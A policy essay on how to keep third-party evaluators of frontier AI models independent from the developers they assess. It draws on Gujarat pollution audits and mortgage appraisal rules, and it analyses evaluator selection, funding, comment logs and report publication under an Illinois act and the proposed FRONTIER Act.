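The best evidence on removing the client's choice of auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required each factory with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit by an outside firm that the factory chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested an alternative.

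The existing system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, but the plant could then choose another lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

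The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and introduced a new system at half of them, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

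Late in the second year, the colleges also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit much as appraisals cluster at the contract price, but here a second measurement showed that many of the readings were false.

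Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new system reporting 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

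Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An honest AI evaluation would likewise have little effect on a developer that could ignore a bad result without penalty.

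Duflo and colleagues can't say how much random assignment contributed. They introduced it together with central payment and back-checks, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other:

- If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep getting work, and back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent.
- If auditors were assigned at random but the fee didn't cover a proper audit, they would still have reason to skip readings.
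- If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and accept a bribe from the plant as well.

Some separate evidence on paying for accuracy comes from the second year, when the bonuses began. Reported pollution under the new system jumped then, though other changes at that time could have contributed.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Copying the whole system for AI would be harder, because a second evaluator would need the developer to provide the same model version and the same access, whereas a college can remeasure a factory's chimney emissions without much help from the factory.

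### What the AI laws require

Both the Illinois act and the federal FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of evaluator with the developer. Both provide for a yearly compliance audit, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a deeper assessment of the largest developers by a licensed independent verification organisation.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
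|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with the act? | Has it followed its own safety framework? | Are its framework and safety practices adequate? |
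| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |

For the two compliance audits, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Like the old ban on contingent fees for appraisers, these rules would still let a developer replace a critical auditor the following year.

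The FRONTIER Act is stricter about verification organisations. The Commerce Department would license only those that demonstrate their independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", and they would have to report their sources of funding. The department would still have to decide what independence means for a business whose clients are AI developers. A verifier might have no investors or directors from the industry and still get most of its income from one developer.

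Another clause would let the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding. The wording appears to let the under secretary use a licensed organisation that the developer didn't choose. If the department did this often, the government would in effect assign the evaluator for some assessments. GAO would also report each year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

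### The argument over competing verifiers

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act see competition for developers' business as an advantage. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a market for verifiers would attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from safety institutes. Each verifier would build a track record and want to protect it. Fathom, a non-profit that helped develop this approach, argues that detailed rules can't keep up with AI, but competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. The government would set the overall standard and could take away the licence of a verifier whose work failed.

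These are good reasons to have several verifiers, but they don't require the developer to choose among them. Verifiers could compete for places on a government panel, and the most accurate could receive more assignments or better pay, as the most accurate auditors did in Gujarat.

King writes that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. A developer would have just as much reason to avoid one known for being strict. The developer can judge speed and price immediately, but the public may not learn that a verifier was too lenient until something goes wrong.

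A developer could get a biased answer even if every verifier were honest. Suppose five licensed verifiers would estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1,000. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the one with the lowest estimate. If verifiers were assigned at random, the average estimate would be 3 in 1,000, although any single developer might still get the most lenient or the strictest verifier.

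More competition makes this problem worse. If verifiers' estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten will be 1.54 below it. The threat of losing a licence should remove verifiers whose work is clearly unacceptable, but a developer can still choose the most lenient of those that remain.

This assumes that developers would shop for leniency. There is no direct evidence about that yet because no verifier has a licence, but the evidence from other markets is discouraging. At New Century, appraisals matched the contract price somewhat more often where appraisers faced more competition. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business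 at stake.

Auditors can also benefit from a reputation for accuracy. The same economists found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even under Gujarat's old system, but the system still produced many false readings.

A verifier's track record is useful only if people can judge its work. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He was speaking about AI assurance in general, but evaluations of the most advanced models are unlikely to be easier to judge, especially for outsiders who see only a redacted report. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues in the same article that accreditors should supervise evaluation firms. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent firms, but a competent firm might still want to please its client.

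### Rotation with few evaluators

The VA rotates work among thousands of appraisers, and 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. By contrast, only a handful of organisations specialise in evaluating the most advanced AI models. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois act's requirements to leave few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

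Random assignment can still work with a small pool. If five evaluators are qualified and two have a conflict of interest with the developer, a draw among the other three prevents the developer from picking the most lenient. Each of the three has a one-in-three chance of getting the next assignment, whether or not it pleased the developer last time. Random assignment doesn't help when only one evaluator is qualified to run a specialised test.

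The same few evaluators would also work repeatedly with the same few developers. An evaluator might want free computing power or access for its own research, and its staff might hope for jobs at the developer. Assigning evaluators by lottery wouldn't remove these reasons to avoid offending developers.

Preparation is a further difficulty. An evaluator may need security clearance from the developer and time to learn its systems before testing can start. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where it is costly for an auditor to get to know a client. Suppose preparation takes four weeks, each evaluation takes three, and a developer releases eight models in two years. A new evaluator for every model would mean 56 weeks of work in total, against 28 weeks for one evaluator assigned for the whole period. (These figures are illustrative.)

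An evaluator on a long assignment may become too sympathetic to the developer. But if the developer can neither end nor renew the assignment, the evaluator at least doesn't have to please the developer to keep the work. At present, evaluators often return to the same developers and depend on them for another invitation.

The assigning body could also vet a panel of evaluators and settle confidentiality terms with each developer before the draw. It could keep reserves for busy periods, as Wagner proposed for the VA. It would also need clear rules for joining the panel, since some appraisers complained that the VA took too long to approve them or rejected them outright. A public record of each draw would make it harder for officials to override the result, as HUD's field offices did.

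Compliance audits would be the easiest place to start. They require less specialised skill than tests for dangerous capabilities, and Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits might learn the work before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The audits also take place once a year rather than in the last days before a launch, so assigning an auditor needn't delay a release. Illinois could change who picks the auditor and keep the rest of its audit rules.

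## Paying AI evaluators without making them dependent

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, have nearly identical rules on paying compliance auditors. An auditor and the company it audits may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Illinois kept both rules in the version the governor signed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

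Neither text defines "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in OpenAI would clearly have one. But the term presumably excludes the hope of future fees, because otherwise no developer could hire the same auditor twice.

The FRONTIER Act has no payment clause for its independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Those rules could ban pay that depends on results, but the bill doesn't require them to.

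A ban on contingent fees for AI auditors, like the old one for appraisers, covers only the current job. An auditor paid a flat fee still has reason to worry about getting next year's contract.

The clauses are also unclear about whether an evaluator can do other business with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. US law already bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services.

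One large evaluation contract already raises this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, whose staff will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A discount on Claude Code could influence Accenture without appearing in the evaluation contract, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has offered one for that purpose. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It has said publicly that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

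### An evaluator with one large client

Suppose an evaluator carries out ten assessments a year at $1 million each. Four are for the same developer, which supplies 40% of the evaluator's revenue. The evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 on each assessment and expects the developer to keep hiring it for three more years. An unwelcome finding would raise the chance of losing that developer by 50 percentage points.

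The condition for when an appraiser would yield to a broker also applies to AI evaluators. Refusing to soften the finding has an expected cost of 0.5 × 4 × $500,000 × 3, or $3 million. Suppose an evaluator that softens the finding has a 5% chance of being caught and losing its licence, along with six years' profit from all its clients. The expected cost of softening is 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million, so the evaluator gains by softening the finding. These figures and those in the table below are illustrative.

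The evaluator's size makes no difference, because a larger firm has proportionally more to lose on both sides. If *s* is the developer's share of the evaluator's profit and *Y* is the number of years' profit it would lose if caught, yielding pays when

*p* × *s* × *T* > *q* × *Y*

As before, *p* is the added chance of losing the client, *T* is the number of years the work would otherwise last, and *q* is the chance of being caught and punished. With these figures, yielding is profitable whenever the developer's share is above 20%. If *q* were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold would be 40%.

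| Remedy | What it changes | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of yielding | Does yielding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $3 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Fixed contract with two years left | Years of work at risk fall from 3 to 1 | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |
| No client may supply over 10% of revenue | Assessments at risk fall from 4 a year to 1 | $750,000 | $1.5 million | No |
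| Developer must give notice and reasons for dismissal | Added chance of losing the client falls from 50 points to 20 | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Evaluator must disclose its funding | Chance of being caught rises from 5% to 8% | $3 million | $2.4 million | Yes |

### Contracts, caps, notice and disclosure

A long contract protects an evaluator only if the developer can't end it early and has to order a minimum amount of work, since the developer could otherwise leave the contract in force and send nothing. The protection also fades as the contract runs out. In its last months, the evaluator could again lose three years of future work by refusing, which would cost it $3 million. A contract that can't be renewed avoids this. Koivula and Tlaie similarly propose that evaluators move to a different developer after a set period, and compare this with the rules for companies listed in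 Britain.

A cap on revenue from one client is simple to check but hard to meet in such a small market. Under a 10% cap, an evaluator with five developers as clients could get at most half its revenue from them and would have to find the rest elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to assess the AI products that ordinary businesses use as well as the most advanced models, which would give evaluators more clients. However, a company that is good at testing recruitment software may not be able to test whether a model can break into computer networks.

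Regulators would also have to choose the percentage. Brundage and colleagues call revenue from a client "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. The principle is sensible, but an evaluator and a regulator could easily disagree about whether 15% is too much. Regulators could use the break-even share in the example to set the number, but it depends on the chance of being caught, which nobody knows.

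The Code made lenders give an appraiser notice and evidence when they removed him from their approved list, but not when they stopped sending him orders. An AI rule would need to cover a developer that doesn't renew an evaluator's contract, and someone other than the developer would have to judge its reasons. Meta set up a version of this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a separate group of trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends.

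Disclosure is the weakest of the four remedies because it works only if someone acts on the information. The rules may also require the wrong details. In Illinois, the audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and the firm's procedures for managing them, but it doesn't explicitly have to state how much of the firm's revenue comes from the developer. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, covers financial dependence, according to Brundage and colleagues. Disclosing the percentage of revenue that comes from the developer would also let a regulator enforce a cap on it.

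Rules on shareholding are easier to write, but an auditor who owns no shares in a developer can still fear losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Many experts on the most advanced AI models own such shares, so a complete ban would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

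### Other sources of money

Under these remedies, the developer is still the evaluator's client. Someone else could pay the evaluator instead, but whoever controls that money may also want a particular answer.

| Source of money | Who would control the payments | Pressure that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fund pooled by developers | The fund's administrator | Developers could cut their contributions or influence the board |
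| Levy required by law | A regulator or a fund it supervises | Politicians and lobbyists could influence the budget or appointments |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors may prefer evaluators who share their views |
| Government testing | Ministers and officials | They may also want the country's AI industry to grow |
| Fees from insurers or customers | The insurer or customer | Each cares mainly about its own losses |

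### The proposal for a pooled fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing research fund.

Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would rise automatically with spending. The largest companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie note that this is similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, although that money is for building capacity as well as paying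 evaluators.

A pooled fund would greatly weaken the threat from any single developer, because an evaluator that criticised one company's model would still get its next assignment from the fund. But developers might all prefer lenient evaluators, and a fund that depended on their goodwill might come to favour them too. Each developer would be happy to see its competitors tested strictly, but none could be sure that strict evaluators would be assigned only to the others.

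The obvious objection is that an industry body would hold the money. Koivula and Tlaie anticipated this and wanted an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They pointed to the Forum's existing research fund, which an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially managed. But Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published the proposal. The Forum has managed the money itself since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

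This shows how easily control can pass to the industry when an independent administrator disappears. It is not evidence of interference. The existing fund has just over $10 million and supports research, so its managers don't decide who tests a member's next model. The founders of an assessment fund could prevent such a takeover by naming a successor in advance and giving the Forum no right to take control.

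Funding arrangements for AI evaluators would also need to stop developers from withdrawing their money after a bad result. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for further contributions. The institute meant to monitor the Home Valuation Code of Conduct had a similar weakness, and it never opened because FHFA decided against the expense.

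### A levy required by law

A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving the fund when they disliked a finding. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale that accounts for the work an evaluation requires. A separately governed fund administrator would then select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither evaluators nor developers could help govern it, and a public body would approve its budget.

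Evaluators would compete for assignments by submitting plans. The administrator would first reject plans without adequate methods, security or staff, then compare the costs of the rest. It would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it submitted the final report. Evaluators could not earn more for a favourable result. They also could not earn more for finding more failures, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate problems.

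The administrator would not normally see the findings, so it couldn't reward an evaluator for a convenient answer. A separate oversight body would review the quality of the work and send its ratings to the administrator.

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in well-funded evaluation. Their precedents are also imperfect matches. U.S. public companies must pay fees to the body that oversees financial auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees for the government to review their clinical trials, but those fees don't fund independent trials. The Gujarat experiment is a closer match because a central fund paid the auditors.

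Illinois has already created a small levy on AI developers. Each large developer must pay its share of what the state spends administering the act. The FRONTIER Act would charge a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. Neither charge pays for audits, but lawmakers could extend either one to do so.

The cost would be modest for the companies involved. Suppose five developers each needed two assessments a year at $2 million apiece. With another quarter added for administration and repeat tests, the total would be $25 million, or $5 million per developer. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so $5 million is at most 0.15% of their average yearly spending. (The number and price of the assessments are illustrative.)

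A levy gives the officials who control the fund the leverage over evaluators that developers would otherwise have. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political changes, budget restrictions and government salary caps could weaken a public body, and suggest that an independent body may be better. It would still need a guaranteed income, because if politicians could cut its budget every year, the developers that paid the levy could lobby them to do so.

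### Donors and governments

An evaluator funded by donors doesn't need a developer's fees. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the amount of testing they want. Recent donations to METR suggest that the best-known evaluators may now have enough money, but new or less famous ones may not.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that donor-funded evaluators are less independent than they appear. Bak-Coleman examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that had called for developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He writes that many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has made AI risk a priority. He also found that the same people had worked for several of these organisations,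 their donors and AI developers.

Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he is hardly neutral about donors who take them seriously. Shared funding and past jobs also don't prove that anyone changed a finding. But his criticism exposes a gap in the rules on payment. An evaluator could have no financial interest in any developer and still depend entirely on a single donor. A cap on revenue from one client should therefore apply to donors as well.

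Governments can pay for testing out of taxes, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. Government testers don't have to win contracts from developers, and a bad finding doesn't reduce their pay. Their independence depends more on whether ministers want to hear bad news about an industry they hope will bring jobs and investment. Government testing agencies also compete with developers for staff, often while offering lower salaries.

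The US government has so far encouraged outside evaluation without paying for much of it. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues criticise this voluntary approach because developers still choose and pay their own evaluators.

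### Insurers and customers

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a direct reason to want accurate evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to a brewery boiler explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. If an inspector passed a dangerous boiler, the association could lose money. Mortgage lenders that sold their loans had a weaker reason to want accurate appraisals.

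Insurers could reward careful AI developers with lower premiums. But a single AI failure could harm people in many countries at once, unlike a boiler explosion. Developers may also buy too little insurance unless the law makes them liable for such harm. Even then, an insurer that has promised to pay up to $500 million loses the same amount in an accident that costs $1 billion as in one that costs $50 billion. It might therefore pay for good tests of common failures and spend too little on tests for rare catastrophes.

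Customers have a similar interest in the failures that would affect them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A large customer could refuse to buy a model without an evaluation it trusted. But customers rarely have the internal information an evaluator needs, and each has a reason to let another customer pay. They may also care more about a model making mistakes in their invoices than about it helping a stranger build a weapon.

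### A broker between developers and evaluators

A company that arranged AI evaluations could negotiate standard contracts, find specialists at short notice, and check each evaluator's security once so that every developer doesn't have to repeat the process. Small research groups might have no other way to handle this administrative work.

But the broker would probably depend on a few large clients, as eAppraiseIT did on Washington Mutual. A developer that disliked one evaluator's findings could complain to the broker instead of threatening the evaluator, and the broker could quietly send the next assignment to someone else.

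The FRONTIER Act could create brokers of this kind without using the name. A developer would choose a verification organisation, which could subcontract parts of the assessment to specialists. The specialists would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the organisation, which would remain responsible for the report. But specialists who wanted more work would have to please the organisation, which would have to please the developer.

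The broker would also take part of the fee. If it kept 30%, roughly what some appraisal management companies keep, a $1 million assessment would leave $700,000 for the evaluator, who might then run fewer tests or use less experienced staff. The broker would earn more by finding someone willing to do the work for $600,000. A fixed charge for the broker, shown separately from the evaluator's fee, would remove that incentive but would not make the broker less dependent on the developer.

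The FHFA study of management companies suggests that hiring a broker is a weak safeguard by itself. The case is stronger for the fund administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose, which would do much of the same work but get its income from a levy.

### Credits, equipment and access

An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. Developers provide free credits for using their models, early versions, computing power and technical help, and they can withdraw any of these after an unwelcome finding. Suppose a small evaluator spends $600,000 in cash a year and also uses $400,000 worth of free credits from one developer. Its accounts may show no income from that developer, even though the developer provides 40% of its resources. A cap or disclosure rule for developer support should count credits at the price another customer would pay.

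Embedded evaluators receive more support of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no fees, meets the financial part of that standard more easily than Accenture does. The operational part is harder to meet for anyone who works in the developer's office on its computers.

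Money from a levy or a donor could replace some of this support. An evaluator could buy credits and its own equipment, and rent computing power from a company that doesn't develop AI. But only the developer could provide an unreleased model or its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. No outsider could study this in the same depth without the company's permission.

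Kalkar and colleagues would therefore take decisions about access away from the developer. The evaluator would list the evidence it needed before starting, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. The developer could object and suggest an alternative, but an arbitrator would make the final decision. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records.

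The Illinois act gives auditors a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require them to read the materials on its premises. Only the auditor the developer has hired that year has this right, so an auditor that isn't hired again loses its access as well as its fee.

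## Protecting findings and catching evaluators who yield

An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor pays can still come under pressure while it writes its report. The developer may dispute the draft, withhold records or keep the finished report private. If the evaluator gives in, someone else has to notice and penalize it.

### What a lender may ask an appraiser to change

A lender may ask an appraiser to correct a mistake or consider further sales, but it may not ask for a higher value only because the loan needs one. Under Fannie Mae's *Appraisal Quality Matters* (2025), a request to change the value must rest on "material and substantive issues", and only the appraiser who wrote the report may change it. If the lender isn't satisfied with the appraiser's answer, it can have another appraiser review the report, or it can order a new appraisal under much the same conditions as in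 the Code.

In 2010, the Los Angeles Times described underwriters at some lenders who checked appraisals against a cheap computer estimate and sometimes cut the appraiser's figure themselves when the two disagreed. Fannie Mae banned such cuts from 1 September of that year. A lender that thought a value was too high then had to raise the issue with the appraiser or order a second appraisal.

Borrowers can challenge an appraisal by requesting a reconsideration of value. Suppose the appraisal of the $300,000 house comes in at $285,000, and the buyer learns that a similar house nearby sold for $302,000 last month. He writes to the lender, identifies the weakness in the report and explains why the missing sale supports a higher value. He may offer up to five such sales and must give a source for each.

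The lender must finish its own review of the appraisal before it starts the procedure. An underwriter or appraisal specialist then checks that the request is detailed enough and sends it to the appraiser in a standard format. The appraiser returns a revised report that explains his conclusions, even if the value stays at $285,000. The buyer can make only one request per appraisal and must make it before the loan closes.

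The appraiser therefore has to respond to evidence rather than to a demand, and if he keeps his valuation, his reasons go on file. By contrast, Washington Mutual's loan staff allegedly sent the same appraisal back several times and stated the value they needed.

Even an honest correction procedure can push appraisals up, because a borrower who needs the loan will challenge a low appraisal but not a high one. Suppose appraisers value 20 identical $300,000 houses, ten at $290,000 and ten at $310,000, so the average is right. If borrowers get five of the low appraisals corrected to $300,000 and nobody challenges the high ones, the average rises to $302,500, although every correction was justified.

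The procedure was still in place in 2026, in a looser form than the one Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced in May 2024. WBK's *GSEs Revise Appraisal Reconsideration of Value Requirements* explains that since 3 September 2025, lenders have had to describe the process to borrowers only when they deliver the appraisal, and no longer at application too. They must record the outcome of a request, but not how it began. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications*, which summarises policy changes up to 24 November 2026, mentions no later change to reconsiderations.

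Federal agencies have their own reconsideration policies. The FHA withdrew its detailed procedure in March 2025 and returned to its earlier wording, but borrowers can still ask for a reconsideration, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD and OMB Announce Termination of Policies Introduced Under PAVE Task Force*. Five regulators issued guidance for lenders in July 2024 (OCC, *Agencies Finalize Interagency Guidance on Reconsiderations of Value*, 2024), and the Federal Reserve still listed it in February 2026. A March 2026 executive order asked regulators to consider requiring fewer appraisals for low-risk loans, which would leave fewer appraisals to dispute (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks*, 2026).

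### A written channel for a developer's comments

AI evaluators could use a similar procedure when a developer reads their draft. The developer would send written comments, each identifying a passage, supplying evidence and explaining why the passage should change. The evaluator would answer every comment, including those that led to no change, and keep both the draft and the revised report. Only the developer's employees with no stake in the release could send comments.

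| Developer's comment | Would the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| The draft names the wrong version of the model | Yes, because anyone can check the fact |
| A bug made two of the 40 test tasks impossible | Yes, if the developer supplies the logs |
| A newer experiment contradicts the result | Yes, if the evaluator can see the full data |
| The tone is too alarming | Only if the comment identifies a statement that the evidence doesn't support |
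| The finding would put the model over a threshold and delay the launch | No |

The log should record each comment when it arrives. If it covered only outcomes, as the record for a reconsideration of value now does, a developer could persuade the evaluator by phone to soften a sentence, and there would be no record of what the developer said. The evaluator could publish the log with its report and give any confidential parts to a regulator instead. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR changed the draft's emphasis and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI. METR disclosed this, but a published log would have let readers judge the changes for themselves.

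A log would not remove the bias in the house example. A developer has much more reason to point out an error that makes its model look too dangerous than one that makes it look too safe. The bias reverses when a high score would help sell the model. A second reviewer with no connection to the developer could look for both kinds of error before the evaluator publishes.

Mortgage rules bar loan production staff from discussing anything that affects the valuation with the appraiser. A ban that strict would make AI evaluations worse. An appraiser with the keys to a house can do most of the work alone, but an AI evaluator may not know whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because someone set up the software wrongly. The developer's engineers can often tell. An innocent mistake in the settings, such as too low a limit on computing power, can hide a dangerous ability.

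The evaluator may also need to talk to the developer about what it finds. If it discovers a way to make the model give instructions for a weapon, it should tell the developer immediately rather than wait for a comment period. It may have to ask for missing records, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation.

A sensible rule would therefore treat help with testing differently from argument about conclusions. The developer's engineers could answer technical questions at any time in a shared channel that stores the messages. They could not discuss what the results meant for the launch, and the developer would have to save its objections for the formal comments. Nobody would have time to read every message, but a regulator could check them if a finding changed between drafts.

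### Access and publication

Developers can also suppress a finding without arguing about it, by withholding relevant records from the auditor or the report from the public. The Illinois act addresses both. In the version engrossed before final passage, the auditor's right of access includes unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act. The report must set out the auditor's methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any material deviation from the act's requirements. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

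The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency by the same deadline. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material.

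A developer could misuse the power to redact. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the signed act, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. If a developer blacked out the account of a serious breach and called it a trade secret, officials might have only the developer's description of the missing passage. But the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so investigators might obtain it later.

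The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee, has almost the same clauses for its yearly compliance audit. But it would also require the developer to send the under secretary for AI security an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

The bill is much stricter about the assessments that licensed verification organisations would carry out. In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay a bad report or ask for a better one before the government saw it. The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks called for it. It would also have to describe any material limit on its access, such as a developer's refusal to hand over records.

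The developer and the verifier would do most of their arguing after the verifier delivered its findings. The developer would have 14 days to give the verifier its plan to fix the problems, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether the plan was adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the findings, including the verifier's opinion of the plan. If a verifier later concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that too.

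| Form of suppression | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding records | Auditor has a right to what it reasonably needs | Same right, and the report must describe any material limit |
| Shelving a bad report | Developer must publish a summary and redacted copy within 30 days | Same deadline, and the government already has the report |
| Redacting damaging passages | Developer must describe and justify redactions | Under secretary can read the full report and review redactions |
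| Relying on an outdated finding | New audit every year | New report at least every six months, with earlier updates if a finding no longer holds |
| Pressing for changes to a draft | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Sounding out evaluators before hiring one | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The last two rows are the most serious gaps. Simultaneous delivery protects only a finished report. A developer would usually learn of a bad finding during testing and could spend weeks arguing against it before the report was finished. The bill lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, so the office could close this gap without a new law by requiring a log of comments. Sounding out evaluators is harder to stop while developers choose their own. Like a broker "dialing for values", a developer could ask several verifiers how they would treat a borderline case and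 hire the most lenient.

The schedule also isn't tied to model releases. A developer could launch a new model the day after a report and sell it for almost six months before the next report was due, unless the verifier or the under secretary stepped in earlier.

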